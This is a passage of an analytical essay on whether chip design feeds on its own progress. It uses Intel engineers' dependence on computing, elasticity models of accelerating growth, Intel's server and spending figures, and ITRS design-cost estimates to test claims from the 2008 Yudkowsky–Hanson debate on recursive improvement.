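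The first concerns the slowest signal paths on a chip, which engineers call critical paths. A signal has to pass through a series of gates and wires before the next tick of the clock, so the slowest path determines how fast the whole chip can run. Engineers simulate the physics of the circuit to find these paths and check that a repair works. The simulations rely on simplifying assumptions that sometimes fail, so engineers leave a safety margin, which a better simulation lets them reduce. According to Harris, available computing power usually limited the quality of the simulation, although a good enough understanding of the physics could also reveal which shortcuts were safe.

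Harris used this example to answer Phil Goetz, who had argued that a company able to manufacture at the next smaller size can simply reuse its existing design. Harris said that shrinking a circuit changes its physics. Different paths may become the slowest, in ways engineers cannot entirely predict, so even a shrunken copy of an old design needs new simulations if it is to run as fast as it could. Another commenter, who said he had designed chips, claimed without giving a source that better simulation had also made the recent manufacturing processes possible.

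Harris's second example is a diagnostic tool. Shortly before he arrived, a colleague had worked out how to watch a chip in operation with a scanning electron microscope. The microscope forms its image with a beam of electrons. Electric charges in a working chip disturb the beam, so the image shows what the circuits are doing. The hard part was coordinating the scanning, the imaging and the control of the chip. The colleague wrote much of the code in Lisp, a programming language, and used the tool to diagnose serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to explain.

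Harris saw a general pattern in which progress often came from new ways of modelling, analysing and collecting data, and was limited by how quickly people could try out and improve the software. Faster computers helped by letting engineers handle more data, finish simulations sooner and use programs that were less efficient but easier to change.

Harris's first example supports his claim better than his second, because it describes work that engineers could do more accurately with more computing power. The second example, the microscope, shows how valuable computers can be even in process development, where one might expect physical experiments to matter most. But the decisive step was an engineer's idea and the code he wrote for it, and Harris didn't say how much slower the project would have been on an older machine. Both examples are one person's recollections, without measurements. Harris's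 knowledge was no longer current by 2008, and he said he didn't know which assumptions Intel's simulation software then relied on.

### Harris's answers to the two tests

Yudkowsky asked Harris to guess roughly how each test would affect Moore's Law, allowing for Intel adapting its methods. Harris warned that the tests compare unlike things, because Intel's computers improve every year in reality but stay fixed in the tests. He preferred to imagine that Intel always had computers from ten years in the future, or always from ten years in the past. He answered separately for chip design and manufacturing.

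| | Computers from ten years later | Computers from ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a design cycle | Hundreds of times shorter | Hundreds of times longer, if nothing else changed |
| Process development | No change, as a cautious assumption | No change, as a cautious assumption |
| Style of design | Much more experimental | Extremely conservative, with wider safety margins |
| Use of several cores | Much more activity in parallel within each chip | Several cores much sooner, because larger single processors would be too hard to design |

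Harris was "moderately sure" that the length of a design cycle would closely follow computing power if the number of designers and the acceptable number of faults stayed the same. He thought the record more or less agreed. Chips had become hundreds of times more complex and much faster, both of which take more computing to simulate, while design cycles had stayed about the same length. *The Curve of Capability* describes the same balance. Another commenter inferred from this balance that sealed computers from the future would bring only a small burst of progress that would soon level off.

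He was much less sure about process development. He had never been a process designer, and he noted that the work requires many physical experiments, most of which faster computers would not shorten. He thought more computing would probably have helped somewhat, but he assumed no effect to be conservative.

The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so faster design cycles alone do not allow more of them. If process development stays the same, sealed computers from 2018 would not shorten the transistor doubling time at all. Moore's Law, strictly defined, would then speed up even less than in Yudkowsky's estimate of one month. Harris thought the difference would appear in what engineers did with the transistors.

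He saw little commercial sense in redesigning much the same chip hundreds of times faster. Intel could have brought out hundreds of times as many different chips, but that would have required a different business strategy, which he did not explore. He expected the company to use the faster simulations to try more radical designs. Only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state at any tick of the clock, so engineers could have made more of them work at once. They might also have built chips that run without a central clock, represent values other than 0 and 1, compute with probabilities or make direct use of quantum effects. Such chips could have been much more powerful with the same number of transistors.

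Harris's figure of hundreds seems too high for the upgrade test. He kept the designers the same, and people need time to read simulation results and decide what to change. If this took even a tenth of a design cycle, no computer could speed up the cycle more than tenfold. A two-year cycle that ran a hundred times faster would be over in about a week. His figure is more plausible for the removal test, because slower machines can lengthen a project without limit. If engineers had spent half of each cycle waiting for computers, machines 100 times slower would make the cycle about fifty times longer, unless the engineers ran fewer simulations and accepted a more cautious design, as Harris expected.

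He also considered what would happen if process development did depend on computing power as strongly as chip design, though he called this "a very big 'if'". The change in computers would then alter the exponent of Moore's Law. His preferred version of the tests keeps a constant gap of ten years. Suppose that the speed of all chip progress is proportional to the computing power available. If Intel always had to use ten-year-old machines, the doubling time would settle at about 5.4 years. At that pace, computing power grows 3.6-fold in ten years, so the old machines are 3.6 times weaker than current ones and each doubling takes 3.6 times as long as the usual eighteen months. If Intel always had machines from ten years ahead, the doubling time would not settle, because faster progress would make the future machines better still, and these would speed up progress again.

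Yudkowsky thanked Harris and wrote, "I had no idea they depended so heavily on actual physics simulations". He understood Harris's argument to depend on serial speed, which had recently stopped rising, and asked whether Moore's Law should therefore slow down. He gave no new estimate for either test.

Two years later, a second engineer, who worked on computer-aided design software, supported Harris's main point in the comments on *The Curve of Capability*. He wrote that the time these programs take to run is a major bottleneck in designing the next generation of computers, and that the people who used his department's code were very interested in making it faster.

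Another commenter doubted that faster hardware was the best remedy. He expected larger gains from research into better design software, which would make the people who write it the bottleneck. He also argued that if computing power were the main constraint, a chip maker could keep perhaps 30 percent of its chips, build supercomputers from them and use those to design better chips. By repeating this, it could pull ahead of its competitors. No company seemed to do this, which suggests that extra computing power was worth less to designers than the money from selling the chips. But the argument assumes that design software can spread its work over many processors, and Harris had said that such software was hard to write and even harder to change.

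## What the thought experiments measure

Yudkowsky expected the conditions imagined in the thought experiments to change an eighteen-month doubling time by one month, while Harris spoke of design cycles hundreds of times shorter. To compare these answers, we need a common scale and some idea of how large an effect must be for the feedback loop to count as strong. Robin Hanson thought the 2008 debate lacked both.

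### Hanson's objections

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson pointed out that "recursive" could mean two things. If it means that several factors encourage one another in a loop, then chip making is recursive, but that doesn't imply accelerating growth. If it means that growth accelerates, then no one can call a process recursive without first showing that its growth does.

Yudkowsky answered with his formula for replacing time with accumulated progress. Hanson could not reconcile this with Yudkowsky's verdict that Engelbart's project was "not recursive enough", because one either makes the replacement or doesn't, and "enough" implies a matter of degree. Hanson also noticed that Yudkowsky's discussion of Intel contained no differential equations and seemed to return to the ordinary sense of a loop, in which more of one thing helps another grow.

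Yudkowsky then stopped treating recursion as something a single system either has or lacks. He called recursion "something by which one version of a system differs from another". For Intel, he asked whether a large change in the engineers' computing power would tremendously slow or speed up their progress, or have "only small fractional effects". Hanson replied that he did not know what separated a tremendous effect from a fractional one. He said Yudkowsky might be able to define the difference in a very simple model, but did not see how to extend the definition to more realistic ones.

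Yudkowsky's reply is an improvement because it replaces a dispute over a word with a measurement that is possible in principle, though Hanson was right that the measurement had no units.

### A common scale

Economists would express the result as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with other inputs held fixed. The elasticity would be 1 if doubling the engineers' computing power doubled the growth rate of chip technology, and 0 if it made no difference. For a large change, one divides the logarithm of the factor by which the growth rate changes by the logarithm of the factor by which computing power changes.

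Each test changes the engineers' computing power by a factor of about 102, whose natural logarithm is 4.62. Shortening the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen multiplies the growth rate by 18/17, or 1.059, whose logarithm is 0.057. The elasticity is 0.057 divided by 4.62, or about 0.012. The table applies the same calculation to other answers.

| Answer | Growth rate multiplied by | Elasticity of the growth rate |
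|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's upgrade test: 17 months | 1.06 | 0.012 |
| Yudkowsky's removal test: 19 months | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| Upgrade halves the doubling time: 9 months | 2 | 0.15 |
| Upgrade answer that Yudkowsky rejected: 1.8 months | 10 | 0.5 |
| Removal answer that Yudkowsky rejected: 1998's rate in transistors per year | 0.01 | 1 |
| Engineers who run on their own chips, 64 times faster | 64 | 1 |

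Of the two answers that Yudkowsky rejected as equally far off, the removal answer is more extreme. It gives computing the same influence as it has over engineers who are themselves software, while the upgrade answer gives it half as much on this scale. A wide range separates Yudkowsky's estimate from both answers, and even an elasticity of 0.15 would be more than ten times his figure. Harris guesses a value close to 1 for chip design and cautiously assumes 0 for process development.

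An elasticity also provides the quantity that Hanson found missing in the case of Engelbart. Saying that Engelbart's project was "not recursive enough" can now mean that better tools raised his team's rate of invention by too small a percentage.

### How much is enough to accelerate

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The paper is about AI research but starts from a standard economic model of innovation that fits any technology. It calls acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate rises as the technology improves, while outside inputs, such as the number of researchers, stay the same. This happens when the elasticity of the rate of improvement is greater than 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it gradually slows.

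Yudkowsky's 0.012 and this threshold are elasticities of different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show that his loop falls short by a factor of eighty. The rate of improvement is the amount added per year, and the growth rate is that amount divided by the level already reached. A technology at level 100 that gains 50 a year has a rate of improvement of 50 and a growth rate of 50 percent. If its level doubles, its rate of improvement must also double to keep the growth rate at 50 percent. An elasticity of 1 for the rate of improvement therefore corresponds to an elasticity of 0 for the growth rate.

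There is a second difference. In the tests, the engineers get different computers but go on working on the same problems. In ordinary years, their computers improve because chip technology has advanced, and the next advance may then be harder. A simple equation keeps these effects apart:

*growth rate = k × C^a × S^(−b)*

Here *S* is the level of chip technology, *C* is the computing power of the engineers' machines, and *k* stands for everything else, including staff and money. The exponent *a* is the elasticity that the tests measure. The exponent *b* describes how fast the problems get harder. It corresponds to what Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the fishing-out effect, in which later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones.

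1. In ordinary years, the engineers' machines improve in proportion to chip technology, so *C* rises in step with *S*.
2. The growth rate is then proportional to *S^(a−b)*, and its elasticity is *a − b*.
3. The rate of improvement is the growth rate times *S*, so its elasticity is *1 + a − b*.
4. This is greater than 1 exactly when *a* is greater than *b*.

Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if better computers speed up research more than harder problems slow it down. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the same condition as a ratio. He divides the gain from the loop by the rate at which problems get harder, and finds that improvements amplify when this ratio is above 1, which is equivalent to the difference between the two being above 0.

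| Help from computers, *a* | Rising difficulty, *b* | Elasticity of the growth rate | Elasticity of the rate of improvement | Doubling time, with *k* constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Halves with every doubling |
| 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 | Halves after about 83 doublings |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | Doubles after 10 doublings |
| 0.012 | 0.112 | −0.1 | 0.9 | Doubles after 10 doublings |

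Even Yudkowsky's tiny effect would meet the condition if chip problems never got harder, but the doubling time would take about ninety years to fall from eighteen months to nine, so nobody would notice for a long time. A loop in which computers are all-important can still produce perfectly steady growth, as *The Curve of Capability* proposes. The condition therefore distinguishes loops that accelerate from those that don't, but it doesn't measure their strength. Yudkowsky's "strong recursion" needs both a large *a* and an *a* greater than *b*.

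The last two rows show why a growth curve cannot replace the tests. The tests are meant to measure one of the two exponents, but a growth curve can be used to calculate only the difference between them. Suppose that a chip industry had to increase its research effort by 5 percent a year to keep an eighteen-month doubling, and that twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. Then *a − b* is about −0.1, but an industry with an *a* of 0.012 and an industry with an *a* of 1 could both have this record.

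Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier research on industries "from agriculture to semiconductors" puts the elasticity of the rate of improvement well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more research effort. If that is right, chip progress does not feed on itself strongly enough to accelerate without more people and money, though it may still depend heavily on computers.

Fast growth is not evidence of a strong loop either. Burtsev points out that high research spending can produce rapid progress even when the ratio is below 1, while a system whose ratio has just passed 1 may accelerate too slowly to detect. In the equation above, more staff would raise *k* and shorten every doubling without changing *a* or *b*.

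Cunningham and colleagues have tried to apply their condition to AI. They measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many performance tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent, and they roughly estimate the actual increase at 9 percent. That estimate is based on a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, which the economists consider very likely too high. They also expect the effect to grow as AI improves. The calculation is crude, but it resembles an upgrade test with real data because it compares what researchers produce with weaker tools to what they produce with stronger ones. Nobody in the 2008 debate had such a comparison for chip engineers.

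### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues' method also answers Hanson's doubt about realistic models. They draw the influences on a technology as a network of arrows, each with its own elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each path to get its strength, then add up the strengths of all the paths that lead from the technology back to its own rate of improvement.

Invented numbers can illustrate Tim Tyler's loop through the wider economy. If a one percent improvement in chips led software companies to produce design programs that were 0.3 percent better, and a one percent improvement in design programs sped up chip research by 0.2 percent, this path would have a strength of 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If the direct path, through faster machines on the engineers' desks, had Yudkowsky's strength of 0.012, the indirect path would be five times as strong, but a test confined to the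 computers at Intel would not measure it.

When several technologies accumulate improvements and help one another, the calculation requires a table of elasticities instead of a simple sum. Burtsev shows that a group of organisations can amplify its own progress even if none of its members could do so alone. Suppose that a chip maker and a maker of design software each have a ratio of 0.6, and that each also passes on gains of that size to the other. The ratio for the pair is then 1.2. Tyler's position is therefore coherent, because the loop can be weak at Intel but strong in the industry around it. But this gives no reason to believe that the actual numbers are large.

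These elasticities leave out time. An improvement helps the next round of research only after it has gone from a chip design to a finished computer on an engineer's desk. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and proves that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. For chips, fabrication alone takes three to four months, and faster computers would not obviously shorten it. A chip industry that met the condition for acceleration would speed up for a while and then settle at the pace its slowest physical steps allowed.

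Ord also shows that accelerating growth does not have to reach an infinite value. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *S* log *S*, for example, growth is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. So Yudkowsky's illustration, in which the formula breaks down after a few years, is only one kind of accelerating loop.

### Why the two tests need not match

Yudkowsky gave nearly symmetrical answers, one month more with old computers and one month less with new ones. A constant elasticity would produce this symmetry. But computers speed up only some of the steps in a real project.

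Suppose that engineers spend 5 percent of a project waiting for computers and that this wait holds up everything else. With machines 100 times faster, the wait shrinks to 0.05 percent of the original project length, and the project becomes about 5 percent shorter. With machines 100 times slower, the wait grows to 500 percent of the original length, and with the other 95 percent added, the project takes 5.95 times as long. The next table shows what happens to an eighteen-month doubling if the engineers don't change how they work.

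| Share of the time spent waiting for computers | Doubling time, machines 100 times faster | Doubling time, machines 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8 months | 3 years |
| 5% | 17.1 months | 9 years |
| 20% | 14.4 months | 31 years |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 76 years |
| 91% | 1.8 months | 137 years |

Faster machines can save at most the time engineers now spend waiting, but slower machines can add any amount of delay. If waiting takes 5 percent of engineers' time, the elasticity for the same industry is 0.011 in the upgrade test and 0.39 in the removal test. Cunningham and colleagues describe the upgrade half of this effect. When two necessary processes add to the total cost and only one of them improves, the elasticity with respect to that process falls towards zero, so progress speeds up and then stalls.

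The table also shows that Yudkowsky's estimate for the removal test, nineteen months, depends largely on how well Intel would adapt. His other estimate, seventeen months, fits a project in which engineers spend between 5 and 6 percent of the time waiting. In the same project, old machines would stretch the doubling time to nearly ten years. To get it down to nineteen months, the engineers would have to cut the longer wait about fiftyfold, by using more machines, writing better programs or running fewer simulations. Yudkowsky did expect Intel to combine many old machines, so his two estimates are consistent.

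How engineers adapt also matters when machines are faster. If they used the faster machines to try more radical designs, as Harris expected, they would produce better chips, and the 5 percent time saving would understate the benefit.

A more recent thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), argues for symmetry by comparing three imaginary AI companies. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Each company has the same total amount of computing but different researchers, whereas Yudkowsky kept the researchers the same and varied their machines.

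- A normal company has 4,000 researchers and one year.
- A slow company has 800 researchers, none of them better than today's average, and one week.
- An automated company has 200,000 researchers, all of them as good as the best people today, and fifty years of working time.

The post's author guesses that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieves. The author argues that anyone who agrees should expect the automated company to be at least ten times faster than the normal one. The author's own guess is twenty times.

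The post lists several exceptions, and one bears directly on chips. A farmer who grows wheat with land and water would lose most of the harvest with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little from a hundred times more. The author doubts that this matters much in AI, because AI researchers increased their computing power more than ten-million-fold in twelve years, so the range over which more computing power helps cannot be narrow. A reader objected that the increase was gradual, and that AI companies had organised their work around the balance of people and machines they had at the time. On this view, the slow company would do much better in a world that had always had its limits than if it were dropped into the present one.

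The author also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people. To them, our normal company would be the improved one, so there seems to be no reason why returns should run out exactly at our speed. The engineers of 1998 are a real counterpart to these aliens. An upgrade test would have given them the computers of 2008, and a removal test in 2008 would have sent engineers back to the computers of 1998. Both tests compare the same two kinds of machine, but their results could differ because the work changed in between. The engineers of 1998 would have used the newer computers on designs with a hundredth as many transistors, so they might have gained little. The engineers of 2008 had far larger designs to check and could have lost a great deal by going back. The argument from symmetry therefore fails to the extent that the problems have grown along with the tools.

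### What a small computing bill would show

Yudkowsky inferred that computing did not limit Intel's research, partly because he guessed that the company spent little on computing. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Tyler replied that the spending figure "doesn't tell us much of interest", because he was looking at the whole economy. The figure is informative for the narrower question about Intel, and economic theory shows how informative.

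Imagine a company that spends $100 million on research, including $1 million on computers. If it manages its money well, it has divided its budget so that the last dollar spent on computers, salaries or equipment buys the same amount of research. One percent more computing costs $10,000 and adds about as much research as $10,000 spent on anything else, or 0.01 percent of the total. The elasticity of research with respect to computing is therefore 0.01, which equals computers' share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues prove this equality for companies that minimise their costs, provided that doubling every input doubles the research. If a company does not minimise its costs, they note, the share still indicates what it believes an additional computer is worth.

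By this reasoning, if the growth rate rises in proportion to research, Yudkowsky's elasticity of 0.012 would correspond to a company that spends about 1.2 percent of its research budget on computers. Research is only a fraction of a chip maker's sales, so the computing bill would be a much smaller share of sales. His guesses about the bill and the tests are therefore consistent.

But the equality holds only for small changes, and the tests involve a factor of 100. The effect of a change that large also depends on how easily the imaginary company can replace computing with other inputs. If the price of computing rises a hundredfold and the company needs just as much of it as before, its computing bill goes from $1 million to $100 million, and its total cost from $100 million to $199 million. With a fixed budget, it could afford only half as much research, and an eighteen-month doubling would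 take about three years. If instead the company can substitute other inputs readily enough to keep computing at 1 percent of its costs at any price, its total cost rises by less than 5 percent and the doubling takes about nineteen months.

The choice between them depends on how well people, experiments and clever software can replace computing. One might look at how computing's share of research spending changed as computing became cheaper. A roughly constant share would suggest that computing is easy to replace, while a shrinking share would suggest that engineers need a certain amount and have little use for more. But each new generation of chips also takes more simulation to check, which could keep the share up even if replacement were impossible. Cunningham and colleagues report that economists' attempts to estimate the corresponding relationship between researchers and computing in AI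 laboratories were inconclusive.

Slow computers can also delay research when spending on computing is low. Engineers may lose half their time waiting for one simulation on a processor that cost a few thousand dollars, and if no faster one is for sale, the computing budget does not reflect the lost time.

### What the questions leave open

Yudkowsky's original wording of the tests allows several readings, and the choice of reading can change the answer more than any fact about Intel.

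- He did not say whether the engineers may buy more machines. In his comments he assumed that they would, but without a limit on spending, the removal test measures Intel's wealth as well as its dependence on computers.
- He did not say at first whether they may change their methods, and added only when he questioned Harris that they could adapt in both tests. Adaptation takes time, so the result for the first year may be far worse than the result for the tenth.
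- The swap could be a single event or a lasting condition. If Intel received the computers of 2018 once, the advantage would be gone by about 2018. If it had to keep its 1998 machines, the handicap would grow from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 in another ten years. With Yudkowsky's elasticity, even this would only lengthen the doubling to twenty months, but with the table's fixed share of waiting time it would bring progress to a halt. Harris avoided the problem by imagining a constant gap of ten years.
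- The wording differs between the tests. For the old computers, Yudkowsky asked about the next generation of chips, and for the new ones about Moore's Law. By the time of the swap, engineers would already have finished part of the work on the next generation, so it would show less of the effect than later generations.
- The sealed boxes might or might not contain the design software of 2018. If they do, they pass on some of the knowledge that the seals were meant to keep out. With old computers there is a similar difficulty, because programs written in 2008 might not fit into a 1998 machine's memory.
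- Only Intel's engineers get different computers. The companies that supply its manufacturing equipment and materials keep their own, which protects process development from much of the effect.
- The score depends on what one counts. Yudkowsky meant the whole range of exponential trends, but on Harris's assumptions, sealed computers from the future would improve what each chip can do and leave the transistor count unchanged. Yudkowsky's critics and defenders could then both claim to have won.

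We can settle most of these points by choosing how to set up the thought experiment. A usable version would give Intel, and no other company, computers that are permanently ten years behind or ahead in speed and price. It would keep the company's research budget and software knowledge the same and allow any change of method. It would measure the effect after several years, separately for the number of transistors per chip and for chip performance. But we can't choose how much of the engineers' time and money computing takes up, or what they could do instead.

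## How far chip design depends on computing

Nobody in the 2008 debate had figures for how much computing Intel used, but Intel's computing staff presented some publicly a few months later. The chip industry had also been estimating since 2001 what a chip would cost to design without recent advances in design methods, which amounts to a removal test for software.

### What the computers calculate

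Logic simulation is the main tool for verifying a chip design. A program reads the code that describes the chip and calculates the value of every signal at every clock tick, and engineers compare the results with what the chip should do. AFCEA, an association for electronics professionals, notes that designers cannot test a new microprocessor on every input it might receive in use. Even a circuit that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38. Engineers therefore never run out of cases to simulate, and they run as many as their time and machines allow.

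Simulation is also slow. Intel wanted to start operating systems and run real programs on the Pentium design before manufacturing it, so it used emulators, which are machines that imitate a circuit in hardware. They ran at a few hundred thousand ticks per second. At 300,000 ticks per second, an emulator takes almost three hours to reproduce one second of work by a 3-gigahertz processor.

Timing analysis adds up the delays of the gates and wires along each route to find the critical paths that Harris described. Delays vary with temperature, voltage and small differences in manufacture, so engineers repeat the calculation for many combinations of conditions. Smaller transistors make the calculation harder. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) is the design chapter of the ITRS, a forecast that the chip industry published jointly to coordinate its research.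 It lists effects that engineers could once ignore but by then had to calculate, such as interference between neighbouring wires and random variation among transistors.

Placement and routing are hard because a chip has so many possible layouts. Twenty gates fit into twenty positions in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, and the typical chip in the 2009 roadmap had 31.6 million gates. No known method finds the best layout of such a chip in a reasonable time, so the software uses rules of thumb and improves a layout step by step. More computing gives engineers a somewhat better layout, or an equally good one sooner. ITRS roughly equates a week of delay with 1 percent of performance, because Moore's Law raises performance by about that much each week. An improvement that delays a chip by ten weeks should therefore raise performance by at least 10 percent to justify the delay.

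At tape-out, engineers also have to correct the mask patterns. In 2008 chip makers printed their finest patterns with light of a 193-nanometre wavelength, although the newest process in production was called 45-nanometre. Light blurs patterns this small, so if the mask were an exact copy of the layout, corners would come out rounded, lines would end too early and neighbouring shapes would distort one another. Optical proximity correction deforms the shapes on the mask so that the blurred print comes out right. The software simulates the print, compares it with the layout, shifts the edges of the shapes and repeats until the error is small enough.

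This work grows with every generation. At each new node, a chip of the same size has about twice as many shapes in each layer. As long as the wavelength stays the same, the blur extends over about the same distance on the wafer, so each shape has more neighbours within that distance, and the software has to allow for all of them. Smaller shapes also tolerate less error, and layers that used to print well enough without correction begin to need it.

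### Intel's computing in 2009 and today

*Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings*, a slide presentation (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009), reports that each Intel chip design required more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters before tape-out, and that Intel had many designs in progress at once. Mask correction took 16,000 to 23,000 jobs for each complex layer of a chip. Intel used 64,000 servers for design, 80 percent of its total. An April version of the presentation, *High Performance Computing for Silicon Design* (Nallapa, Austin and colleagues, 2009), gives 65,000 servers and 70 percent.

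The latest figures are in Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues (2025), in *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy*.

| | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers used for chip design | 64,000–65,000 | More than 427,000 |
| Share of all Intel's servers | 70–80% | About 92% |
| Design jobs per week | More than 100,000 simulations for each chip | More than 308 million jobs of all kinds, for all chips |

The job counts are not comparable, because the later one covers the whole company and includes jobs that last only a few seconds. Capacity is a better measure. Krishnapura and colleagues report that Intel's capacity for tape-out work grew 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024. It doubled about every two years, almost exactly the historical pace of the transistor count. Capacity for all design work grew 35-fold from 2010 to 2024, doubling every 2.7 years.

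These growth rates fit the view, in Harris's comments and *The Curve of Capability*, that the engineers' task grows about as fast as their machines improve. But they do not show that the engineers needed all of this capacity, because computing also became much cheaper, and a company will buy more of something cheap even if it gains little from each extra machine.

One Intel project gives a more direct measurement. For its 45-nanometre process, Intel built a high-performance computing system for tape-out, a large cluster with servers, storage and network planned together. Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports that tape-out took 10 days for the first 45-nanometre processor, compared with 25 days for the first 65-nanometre processor, which was done without the system. Intel valued the system's net benefit at $44.72 million.

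The fifteen days saved are about 3 percent of an eighteen-month doubling, equivalent to about 2 percent in performance by the roadmap's conversion between time and performance. Yudkowsky had predicted that a hundredfold improvement in all of the engineers' computers would save one month. Intel saved half a month at one stage with a much smaller improvement, even though the newer chip's masks needed more computing. However, the two chips were different products, so other changes may have contributed. The saving also speeds up Moore's Law only if the rest of the company was waiting for the tape-out.

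### What share of research spending goes on computing

Yudkowsky's argument from Intel's budget depends on the cost of all this computing, but neither Intel's slides nor its later reports give a total, so what follows is a rough estimate. If a server in 2009 cost $5,000 and lasted four years, Intel's 64,000 design servers cost $80 million a year. Krishnapura and colleagues report that servers made up about a quarter of the cost of Intel's design data centres in 2010, with the rest going on storage, staff, buildings and other items, so the total would be about $320 million a year. If Intel's research budget was about $6 billion, computing took up about 5 percent of it.

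This estimate depends on server prices, and other plausible prices would put the share between 3 and 10 percent. It also leaves out design software. Kahng, Lee and Li reported in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016) that the revenue of design software makers was just over 2 percent of the chip industry's. If chip makers generally spent 17 percent of their sales on research, as Intel did, design software would have cost them about 12 percent of their research budgets. But much of that money pays for programmers rather than computing.

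A 5 percent share is about four times what Yudkowsky's one-month estimate would imply for a company that divides its budget well. If the share stayed at 5 percent whatever the price of computing, machines 100 times as powerful would shorten an 18-month doubling to about 14 months, and machines 100 times weaker would lengthen it to about 23 months. If Intel could not substitute anything for computing, the weaker machines would make research six times as expensive, and the doubling would take about nine years on a fixed budget.

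Intel's later spending gives some evidence about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Krishnapura and colleagues report that from 2010 to 2024, the cost of a unit of design computing fell by 96 percent, Intel's use of it rose to 35 times its earlier level, and total spending on it rose by a third. These figures fit easy substitution, but they also fit a need for more computing with each new generation of chips. Spending had reached about twice its 2010 level in 2022 before falling.

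### When designing by hand stopped being possible

Engineers began using computers to design chips when circuits were still small. According to the Computer History Museum's *1966*, an account of early design tools, by that year IBM engineers were entering circuits on graphical displays, checking them for errors and converting them automatically into mask patterns. These tools saved time and prevented mistakes, but engineers could still have done the work without them.

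This changed around 1980. In *VLSI Design Methodology*, Lattin (1979), who worked at Intel, warned that a chip with 100,000 transistors would take 60 person-years to lay out and check with existing methods. He expected chips to pass that size by 1982. At the same rate, a processor with two billion transistors would take 1.2 million person-years. This overstates the problem, because much of a processor is memory made of identical cells, but no plausible correction would bring the work within reach of a human team. By 1986 a typical 32-bit microprocessor could have 400,000 transistors, and *Large Chip Methodology* (1986), an Intel report, said that this complexity severely tested engineers' ability to use the silicon.

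As the number of transistors grew about fourfold with each generation of processor, Intel let software do more of the designing (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, 2016). In the 1980s the company worked with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a design process based on synthesis, in which engineers describe what a circuit should do and software produces the network of gates. The rest of the industry later adopted this approach. By 1999, Intel needed more than 100 software tools to design, check and test a microprocessor (Spirakis, *Designing for Success*, 1999).

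Chip design has depended on computers for more than forty years, though the first synthesis programs ran on the much slower machines of the 1980s. Intel's processors were not essential to the work at first. According to Krishnapura and colleagues, Intel finished moving its design work from computers with RISC processors, a competing type, to ones with its own type only between 2000 and 2006.

### The roadmap's removal test

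The ITRS design chapters contain a model that compares the cost of designing a typical chip with current methods to what designing the same chip would cost if design methods had not advanced since about 1990. The 2009 figures cover hardware design but not the software that runs on the chip.

| Edition | Design cost with current methods | Design cost without the advances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
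| 2001 | $15.1 million | $342.4 million | 23 |
| 2003 | $20.1 million | $629.8 million | 31 |
| 2009 | $15.7 million | About $1,800 million | 115 |
| 2011 | $25.7 million | About $7,708 million | 300 |

The model is simple enough to reproduce. In ITRS's 2001 edition, the chip is for a handheld organiser and has 3 million logic gates.

1. In 1990 an engineer could design 4,000 gates a year, so the chip would take 750 engineer-years.
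2. By 2001 advances in design methods had raised this to 91,000 gates a year, so the chip took 33 engineer-years.
3. An engineer cost $181,568 in 1990, including overheads, and this rose by 5 percent a year. Design software cost $99,301 per engineer and rose by 3.9 percent a year. Together they came to about $462,000 in 2001.
4. Multiplying this sum by the engineer-years gives about $15 million with the new methods and $346 million with the old ones, close to the published figures.

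The ratio grows from one edition to the next because engineers become more productive. By ITRS's 2011 edition, engineers were designing 300 times as many gates a year as in 1990. The formulas in the 2003 edition don't price computers separately but include them in general overhead.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact numbers. The market-research firm Gartner Dataquest measured engineers' productivity for the roadmap, but a Japanese working group put the 1999 figure six to twelve times higher. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011), a comment another market-research firm wrote after an industry conference, reported that several people said the cost chart relied on data from one company and one design. The specialists who wrote the chapters also had an interest in the result, since they were arguing that the industry invested too little in design methods.

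The comparison also assumes that nobody would have adapted. No company would pay $1.8 billion to design a chip for a portable device. It would choose a simpler chip, and designs would then have "less valuable content", according to the roadmap. The model therefore estimates the cost of building the same product with old methods, while Yudkowsky's removal test is about how much progress would slow after engineers had changed their plans.

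### Better software and faster machines

The roadmap's comparison removes design methods, only some of which are software. ITRS lists a separate productivity gain for each advance, so one can group the advances by type and multiply the gains within each group.

| Type of advance, 1993–2007 | Examples | Productivity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of finished circuit blocks | Small blocks in 1997, large blocks in 1999, very large blocks in 2007 | 18 |
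| Design software and modelling | Automatic layout in 1993, combined layout tools in 2001, verification tools in 2003, more abstract modelling in 2005 | 5 |
| Broader jobs for engineers | One engineer takes a block from code to finished layout, from 1995 | 1.6 |
| All of these together | | 150 |

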